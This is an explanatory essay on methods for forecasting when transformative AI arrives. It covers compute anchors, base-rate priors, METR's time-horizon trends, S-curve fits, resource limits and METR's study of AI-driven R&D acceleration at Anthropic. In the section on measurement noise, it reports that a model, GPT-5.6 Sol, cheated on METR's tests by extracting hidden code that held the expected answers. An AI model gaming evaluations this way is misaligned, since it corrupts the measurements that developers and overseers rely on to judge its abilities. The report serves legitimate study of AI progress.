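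*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* argues that the outcome vindicates Yudkowsky and isn't explained by bad luck with one input alone. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms with hardly any bearing on how humans became intelligent. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the estimate barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor. *Contra* compares this to an economist whose forecast for next year's growth averages a sensible figure with small chances of the Second Coming and of an alien landing. The extremes may cancel, but a minister who saw them would question the sensible figure too. This is a reason to distrust Cotra's method, though it doesn't identify an error in the anchor on which the forecast mainly depends.

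*Contra* makes a stronger point about what drove progress after 2023. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier steps in the series had each taken about a hundred times as much. Part of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer while they answer a question, and Cotra's model has no term for that. A commenter objects that the gain amounted to about two years of progress and can't grow much further, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Even so, two years is noticeable in a forecast that is now about the next ten years.

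According to Open Philanthropy's account, Davidson's framework explicitly assumes that developers will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up approaches within the current paradigm, without any new paradigms. Anyone who forecasts from resources needs some version of this assumption. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, simply made larger, would level off not far above GPT-3. The assumption has so far held better than he expected, though less strictly than the framework requires.

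The late median has a less charitable explanation. A commenter on *Contra* remarks that any bureaucracy can produce a long report with equations whose conclusion doesn't shock it. If Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithms and found a median in the early 2030s, she might have looked harder for reasons to raise the other numbers. This is speculation about her motives, and she did publish her inputs and her doubts about them, which allowed Crox to find the error.

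### Counting past failures

A forecaster might instead ask what an outsider would expect, without measuring abilities or resources. Suppose someone went into isolation when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort people had made and whether they had succeeded. In his report on "semi-informative priors", Davidson studied what this person should believe. A prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence.

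In a second essay, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky traces Davidson's method to an old puzzle about the sunrise. If someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Pierre-Simon Laplace's answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which leaves a 1/(N + 2) chance that it won't. For AI, N is the number of years without success, so the same rule gives a 1/(N + 2) chance of success in the coming year.

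Laplace's rule gives even odds of success in the very first year, which is absurd for an ambitious technology. A more general rule puts the chance in the coming year at

1 / (N + m)

where 1/m is the chance that seemed reasonable for the first year. Laplace's case is m = 2. To get the chance over the next k years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them. Nearly everything in the product cancels, and what remains is

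chance of success within k years = 1 − (N + m − 1) / (N + k + m − 1)

If AI research started in 1956, N is 65 in 2021. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance of success by 2036, 15 years later, is 1 − 364/379, or about 4%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 it would be about 8%, and with 1 in 1,000 about 1.4%.

Counting calendar years understates the effort because the number of researchers and the computation they use have grown so fast. If the 15 years to 2036 contained as much work as all the years since 1956, they would count as 65 tries instead of 15, and the probability would rise from 4% to 15%. Davidson considered several measures of effort, and his best guess for the probability of human-level AI was 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

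Measuring effort instead of calendar years also makes the forecast depend much less on the chosen start date, because nearly all the research and computation has happened recently. If a forecast based on calendar years started at the dawn of civilisation, 10,000 years ago, on the grounds that people have wanted to build thinking machines since then, the chance by 2036 would fall to less than 0.2%.

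The method ignores everything that a capability forecast would use. Between 2021 and 2026, AI systems learned to program and to do advanced mathematics. In the formula with m = 300, those years count only as five more years of failure, so the annual chance falls from 1 in 365 to 1 in 370. This is a reasonable way to find a starting point, which is how Karnofsky uses it, but it would be a strange way to arrive at a final answer. His own figure for 2036 was over 10%, and since the outsider's figure is already 8%, he concludes that the evidence from AI itself doesn't need to raise the estimate much.

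### Which past cases count

A forecaster gets the 1 in 300 by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to this one to supply a base rate, and working out how often they succeeded. Any event belongs to many such sets, and they give different rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Collecting more data can't solve it, because more data about a poorly chosen set only makes the estimate of that set's rate more precise.

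In his essay, Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15–30%, largely because of AI. One could instead treat this century as a single draw from all the centuries of human existence. If humans have been around for between 50,000 and 5 million years, and the future is about as long as the past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and the chance for this one is at most 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replies that most of those centuries had tiny populations and almost no technical progress. He prefers to ask when civilisation will spread across the galaxy. Supposing that this happens within the next 1,000 centuries, he gets a chance of 1 in 1,000 for this one. Changing the reference class in this way narrows the gap, but the result is still more than a hundred times lower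 than his own estimate.

A forecast based on economic growth depends on how far back one looks. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for 200 years, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year, which seems wildly unlikely if those two centuries are the reference class. Over the whole of economic history, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and Karnofsky cites a projection from the full record that leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The recent steady growth makes him especially doubtful about transformative AI by 2036, but he thinks it could be a pause in the acceleration.

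A third possible class is earlier predictions about AI. Yudkowsky used it against Cotra, citing a half-serious law, credited to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of around 2050. Karnofsky objected that past forecasts don't fit the law especially well, and that "a few decades away" may have been a good answer for the last few decades. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, everyone who said in 2000 that it was thirty years away would have been exactly right. He also denied that the field has been through repeated waves of hype about human-level machines. Predictions of such machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software.

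Bartha's test for analogies also works for reference classes. We first explain the past cases, then check whether the explanation applies to the new one. Most start-ups don't become the next Google because many compete for very few places at the top, and the next start-up will face the same competition. No century before the twentieth produced transformative AI, mainly because nobody had a computer. That reason no longer applies, so those centuries tell us little about when transformative AI will arrive.

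## Testing whether the trend will continue

In step 2 of a trend forecast for time horizons, the forecaster chooses a doubling time and assumes it will hold until the horizon reaches the required length. They can check how steady the doubling time has been and whether other curves fit the existing data equally well.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise as they worked through tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. The 170 tasks ranged from short pieces of routine software work to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded how often each model succeeded.

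Models usually complete the tasks that people finish quickly and fail at the ones that take people a long time. To find the crossover point for a model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, using a method called logistic regression. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

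Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is one half.

The same curve is easier to read as the model's odds of success on a task, which are (h/t)^β. Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 1. The odds are then 8 to 1 on a one-hour task, an 89% chance of success, and 1 to 2 on a 16-hour task, a 33% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so this model's 80% time horizon is 2 hours.

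METR then takes the models that were the best available when they came out, plots the logarithm of h against release date, and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Ge and colleagues report an R² of 0.98, meaning the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of h.

### One chart, several doubling times

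Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 when it released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks. The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes and which tasks METR uses.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
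|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (95% interval 162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure for the new tasks still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't retest those models.

Changing the test tasks changes the estimated doubling time, even for the same two models. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4 in November 2023 and GPT-5 640 days later, in August 2025. On the old tasks, their horizons were 8.5 and 138 minutes, which is four doublings, or one every 159 days. On the new tasks, they were 3.6 and 214 minutes, which is nearly six doublings, or one every 109 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall.

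The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, METR has overstated the latest models' horizons and understated the recent doubling time.

It isn't obvious which years of data a forecaster should use. Including models from before 2024 makes the forecast too slow if the pace really changed that year, but excluding them throws away good data if the apparent change is noise. A forecast based on a short window also depends heavily on the last few measurements. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports METR's estimate of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the central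 estimates imply a doubling every 104 days. The low end of the Opus interval implies a doubling time of just over a year, and the high end about six weeks. Lee concludes that nobody can say whether the acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact.

Later estimates of the doubling time have fallen between METR's figures of 89 and 131 days. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the METR chart before a November 2026 revision.

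### From doubling times to dates

To turn these into dates, a forecaster needs a starting value. The longest horizon METR had reported by the summer of 2026 was "at least 16 hours", for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If transformative AI needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 125, or about 7 doublings. The doublings count from early 2026, when METR measured the model.

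| Doubling time | Wait | Working-year horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 1.7 years | late 2027 |
| Four months (later estimates) | 2.3 years | mid-2028 |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 2.5 years | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.7 years | late 2029 |

Two forecasters who fit a straight line to the same data, with the same starting value and threshold, can therefore differ by two years because one starts the chart in 2019 and the other in 2024. This difference arises before either considers whether the future will resemble the past.

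The 2,000-hour threshold is also an assumption. Kwa and colleagues used a month of human work instead, and predicted that AI would automate many software tasks of that length within five years. A one-month threshold cuts the 7 doublings to about 3.4, so the wait from early 2026 is ten months at the fastest rate in the table and 22 months at the slowest. Requiring a higher success rate delays the date. Naam notes that the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was 4 hours, so the horizon would have to double 9 times before AI could complete year-long projects four times out of five.

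The starting value is also uncertain, because the tests have too few long tasks to measure the latest models well. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements in that range unstable. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

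Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such runs, and that METR trusts neither figure. At the four-month doubling rate, choosing one figure over the other would move the forecast date by a year and a half.

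METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds harder tasks, including some with much longer estimated human times and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse at tasks that require judgment. This latest evidence on step 2 supports the trend continuing for the kinds of task METR has always used.

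### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Nothing grows exponentially forever. Many processes follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts like an exponential, begins to slow at a midpoint, and flattens towards a ceiling. A straight line on METR's chart might be the lower part of such a curve.

A little algebra shows why this is hard to rule out. Let K be the ceiling, L the height of the S-curve at some date, and E the height that the early exponential would have reached by the same date. For the standard S-curve,

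L = E / (1 + E/K), and therefore L/E = 1 − L/K

The percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. Suppose the ceiling on time horizons is 160 hours, or four working weeks. When the horizon reaches 16 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% lower than it would be with no ceiling. METR's estimates are too imprecise to detect that difference. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Yet with a ceiling of 160 hours, AI would never reach a time horizon of one working year, which the exponential passes within a few years.

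Even at the midpoint, where the horizon is half its ceiling, the S-curve is only one doubling below the exponential. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is more than one doubling above the estimate, so one model's score can't reliably show that growth is levelling off. Scores from several models give a better indication, but METR tests all the models on the same tasks, so some errors are shared and don't average out.

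The slope is hardly more informative. On an S-curve, the growth rate also falls by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling reached, so a doubling time that starts at 89 days is 99 days when the curve is 10% of the way up. Switching between METR's old and new tasks changes the estimated doubling time by more than that.

### The S-curve forecast of February 2026

Ge and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and reported a midpoint far in the future. With newer data, Ge and colleagues found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past.

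They then proposed an explanation. Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Ge and colleagues treat these as separate technologies whose effects multiply:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

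B is the quality of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning (zero for a model without reasoning), and the γs are constants. B and R each follow their own S-curve over time.

The product of several S-curves can look like a single exponential. While two S-curves are far below their ceilings, each grows by a steady percentage, and the percentages add up. When one flattens, the other can keep the product rising. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and stops growing soon after the last curve passes its midpoint. In their fit, base models passed their midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

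They measured fit by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between curve and data. It was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as METR publishes them, the typical errors are about 5, 14 and 18 minutes. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the data. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model they used, runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

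The measure also favours the single S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm. Squaring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the most recent models. A 10% error on Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about ten times as much to the total as a 100% error on GPT-4's five minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested each curve only on the data they had used to fit it, and that their model has more parameters than METR's. They call their model an alternative to METR's forecast, not a definitive rebuttal.

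### Levelling-off predicted too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends but argues that this doesn't show when. He puts the forecast by Ge and colleagues at the top of a list of cases where forecasters predicted an S-curve's slowdown too early. The next model released after their analysis performed above their curve.

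His other cases come from demography and energy. In countries where the birth rate was falling steadily, the United Nations repeatedly predicted that the fall was about to slow, but it continued at the same pace. In the official solar power forecasts that A. E. Hoekstra collected, forecasters predicted year after year that installations would level off, but installations kept growing. Alexander concludes that anyone who expects AI progress to stop short of some level should either present a model of what drives that progress or explain why an unexplained trend shouldn't continue for about as long as it already has.

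Newer models have far exceeded the single S-curve forecast. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which this forecast put around June 2025. The leading models then had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's old tasks (94 for OpenAI's o3 in April, 109 for xAI's Grok 4 in July), so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR's estimates for 2026 are 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. The newer tasks produce longer horizons, by 55% in GPT-5's case, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

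The two-part model's forecast almost coincides with METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. If an AI model from the first half of 2026 scores far above both, then both forecasts were too slow. But we can't tell from its score whether growth has a ceiling, because an S-curve with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling would fit all the points, including the new one.

The errors in the cases on Alexander's list, like those in Erdil's examples, all go in the same direction, but Alexander also gives an example of the opposite error. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. It then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because ramjets had reached their limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better engine. Anyone who had extrapolated the trend at that point would have been badly wrong.

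Ge and colleagues are right that a trend can closely fit an exponential and still plateau, and Alexander is right that knowing a trend will eventually plateau isn't enough to predict when. Both would settle the question by studying what drives the trend. Ge and colleagues say we need knowledge of the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough like reasoning. Alexander says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it, as an epidemiologist can forecast the end of an outbreak from the number of people still able to catch the disease.

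### A forecast from September 2024

Another way to test an extrapolation is to backtest it: make the forecast using only the data available in an earlier year, then compare it with what happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a backtest of the method behind the ECI.

Their method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D. It predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

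score = σ(α × (C − D))

where α says how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in any trend. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The leading models improved by about 0.55 a year, close to a straight line.

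The backtest fitted a line to models released before September 2024 and extended it for a year. The resulting forecast slightly underestimated progress. The cutoff was deliberately set at the worst moment for the forecast, just before o1-preview, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The linear forecast therefore had only a modest error despite a change in method.

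However, slight differences on this scale are large differences in hours. Ho and colleagues convert capability (C) to METR's time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). When they allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with capability growing by 0.352 a year before it and 0.689 a year after. A forecaster who had kept to the earlier rate would have been 0.34 too low after one year, which by the formula makes the time horizon too low by a factor of about 3.5.

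It is uncertain whether progress really accelerated in 2024. The ratio of the two slopes is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for calling a change an acceleration. They also tested their procedure on synthetic data in which progress never sped up, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. With that many false positives, detecting an acceleration raises the odds that one occurred by a factor of 2.6 at most, even if the procedure never misses a real one. Kwa and colleagues' data on time horizons give some support, since they show a possible change in doubling time from seven months to four in 2024. But many of the same models are in both data sets, so the two results are not independent.

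METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the acceleration comes from comparing recent progress with a slow period.

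The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. Zvi observes that with public models alone, the data could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with growth at the same pace before and after. The unreleased models in METR's graph make that reading much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the points well.

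A jump and a change of slope can look alike for a few months, but a jump brings the forecast date forward only once, while a steeper slope shortens every later doubling. dprkay reads METR's trend line for Anthropic as rising by 29 points a year. Naam distrusts such conversions but reports a rule of thumb that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's index, the horizon doubles every nine weeks at the new pace, compared with every four months at the old one. The nine doublings from 4 hours to a working year would then take about a year and a half instead of three years.

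### Checks to run on a trend

A forecaster should first refit the trend over every reasonable window and report all the resulting dates. She should also refit it without the newest model, which usually has the widest confidence interval and affects the slope most because it is at the end of the line. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases entirely, so the models in the trend partly depend on what METR had time to test.

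The table below gives the wait for the trend to go from 16 hours to 2,000 hours under four assumptions about the curve. In the first three, the doubling time stays constant, or shrinks or grows by 10% with each doubling. In the last column, growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours.

| Doubling time at the start | Constant | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer | Ceiling of 4,000 hours |
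|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Four months | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 196 days | 3.7 years | 2.8 years | 5.1 years | 4.3 years |

If the ceiling is twice the 2,000-hour threshold, the wait is only one doubling time longer, but if the ceiling is below the threshold, the horizon never reaches it. Present data aren't enough to distinguish these cases. The table shows how much the date depends on the shape of the curve, but not how probable each shape is. The forecaster has to estimate those probabilities from what she knows about the causes of progress.

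Finally, she should hold out recent data and see which version of the trend would have predicted them. METR's figures allow such a test. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks. Kwa and colleagues published their paper the next month, with seven months as their main estimate of the doubling time and four months as the possible new rate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, the two rates give these predictions.

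| Model | Predicted at seven months | Predicted at four months | METR's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2–8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.3 hours | 12 hours (5–66) |

Both times, the seven-month rate predicts a value below METR's interval, while the four-month rate predicts one inside the interval but below the central estimate. The 89-day rate gives a closer figure for Opus 4.6, about 15 hours, but METR calculated that rate in January 2026 from data that already covered most of the period, so this doesn't count as a prediction.

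A forecaster in early 2025 would therefore have done better to trust the recent acceleration than the long record. This is one test, from one starting model, over a single year. The horizon doubled about three and a half times in that year, and it would need to double about seven times to go from 16 hours to a working year.

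## Testing whether the causes of progress will stay the same

Holding out recent data can show whether a trend was steady while its causes were steady, but not what the trend will do when they change. If a runner's times have improved every year because she trained more each year, a curve through her times will predict next year's well, unless she is already training every hour she can. To judge step 2, a forecaster has to ask what caused the growth so far and how much more those causes can increase.

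### The Lucas critique

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low in years when inflation was high. Some concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. In the 1970s, many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment. In 1976, Robert Lucas explained why forecasts of this kind fail, and economists now call his argument the Lucas critique.

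A toy example shows how it works. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, really depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expect:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than expected, firms mistake the rise for extra demand and hire more people. As long as everybody expects 2% inflation, the data fall exactly on the line

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

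An economist who fits a line to inflation and unemployment data from years when people expected 2% inflation predicts that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 4%. But if the government holds inflation at 6%, people come to expect it, and unemployment goes back to 6%. More data from the earlier years would only have made the economist more confident in the wrong prediction.

Lucas concluded that a fitted relation summarizes decisions people made under one set of conditions, and that people will decide differently when conditions change. He wanted economists to base their forecasts on things a new policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what technology allows.

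Trends in AI also result from the decisions of investors, companies and researchers, who have been reacting to the results so far and to what they expected next. Their reactions can keep a trend going as well as break it. When companies found that they could get more from reasoning than from another increase in model size, they moved their effort to reasoning, and time horizons kept rising. A trend can be steadier than any one of its causes if people have other ways to make progress.

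### Money and computation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of how fast the main inputs to AI have grown. The table adds revenue figures from Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

| Input | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| Computation for training a model | 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3 times a year |
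| Staff at leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times a year, 2023–2025 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 to 10 times a year, depending on the study |
| Revenue of leading companies, without Google's Gemini | 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, 8 times a year in early 2026 |

The growth in computing power can't last long without enormous spending. On Cotra's price trend, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computing power each year, so spending must grow about 2.5 times a year for computing power to grow 3.3 times. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil puts spending on the chips of NVIDIA, the main supplier, at about $100 billion in 2024, and treats $10 trillion a year as a generous figure for the distant future. Growing 2.5 times a year, spending would reach $10 trillion by 2029, which would be close to a tenth of everything the world produces. Unless AI had made the whole economy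 grow much faster by then, growth in computing power would have to slow to little more than the rate at which chips get cheaper.

How much this delays transformative AI depends on how much of the progress needs extra computation. Computing power that grows by a factor of 3.3 a year doubles every seven months. If growth falls to a factor of 1.32 a year, doubling takes two and a half years, about 4.3 times as long. On the pessimistic assumption that all progress needs extra computation, the doubling time for time horizons lengthens by the same factor. The table applies this slowdown from the start of 2030 to an 80% time horizon that stood at 4 hours in early 2026.

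| Doubling time before 2030 | One working year, no slowdown | One working year, slowdown | Ten working years, no slowdown | Ten working years, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | early 2029 | early 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 196 days | early 2031 | 2034 | late 2032 | 2042 |

The slowdown doesn't affect the fastest forecast, which reaches its target before the money runs out, but it delays the slowest by nearly a decade. A forecaster who expects growth in computation to slow around 2030 should therefore put more probability before 2030 than just after it, with a long tail of later dates, rather than add a few years to every date.

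Money could also run short sooner. Erdil points out that the revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, about ten times in all, but has doubled at most twice since then after inflation. He forecasts that the growth rate of AI revenue will fall by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose seven doublings remain and the first takes a year. All seven would take 26 years with this slowdown, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate. The slowdown explains most of the difference between his median forecast of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and the much shorter forecasts he was answering.

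Todd's figures show that revenue growth has sped up since Erdil wrote. He explains that Anthropic's revenue, which is growing about tenfold a year, now makes up a larger share of the total, while OpenAI's is growing three- to fourfold. The faster growth helps pay for more chips, which brings the date nearer. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. That investment depends on investors' expectations, which can change in a week.

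### Chips, power and the one-off shift to reinforcement learning

Even with enough money, companies have to find sites and electricity for their data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That is less than buyers spent on NVIDIA chips in 2024 alone, so the effect is still small. If it grows, it will delay transformative AI, whereas a chip that is cheaper or needs less power would bring it sooner.

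Companies have also devoted more of their computation to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, predicts that time horizons will return to a slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computation. When its share was tiny, a company could increase the computation used for it far faster than it could buy chips. Raising the share from 1% to 50% gives a fiftyfold increase on top of the growth in chips. A company can't repeat that increase, since the share can't exceed 100%. The slowdown would push back dates based on extrapolating the rate since 2024, though the essay's median forecast is still three years to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

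### Data, algorithms and people

Companies train models on text that people have already written, on examples they commission, and on practice tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. Better filtering of existing text seems to give only a one-time boost. Practice tasks are more promising, since AI systems could help to write them. A shortage of data would delay transformative AI, and automating the production of good tasks would bring it sooner. Anson Ho's group at Epoch AI found that most algorithmic improvements let a model get more out of the same data, which makes a shortage less likely.

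Algorithms are harder to forecast because researchers disagree about how fast they have been improving. Estimates run from 3 times a year for the first stage of training to 10 times for the whole process. The gains may also depend on computation. In a study by Hans Gundlach and others that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, algorithms improved 2.5 times a year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5 times at small scale. An extreme version of this makes the difficulty plain. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the computation for training, and suppose that

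capability = min(A, T) × T

With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. If researchers raise A to 1,000 and nobody buys more chips, capability stays at 100. A shortage of chips would then delay the date both directly and by stopping better algorithms from helping. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found large-scale methods mainly because they had more and more computation to use. If computation stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that use it more efficiently, as Lucas would expect.

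The number of human researchers has the clearest limit. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would employ about 11 million people after seven years. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort, because the easier ideas are found first. So when hiring slows, progress should slow too, and transformative AI should arrive later than forecast, unless something else can do the researchers' work.

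### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI systems might do that work, and METR has published the most detailed outside study of whether they already do. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

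The assessment, published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A forecaster of the whole field has some reason to prefer 1.4, but if she thinks the fastest company will get to transformative AI first, she needs that company's figure.

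METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from a pace of 1 to a pace of 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the difference, and without it the pace would be 1.2. METR reached this figure partly by elimination. It was confident that training computation hadn't begun to grow faster. A wave of hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that these can't account for how long it has lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a common name for research feedback, though some people use it only when AI does the work without human help.)

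The other support is Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express reports that users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast.

People tend to overestimate how much AI raises their productivity. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt even those estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls an earlier claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that AI helps as much as having employees work four times as fast at everything. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they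 used to, but the company's own *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates from the same code figures that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree.

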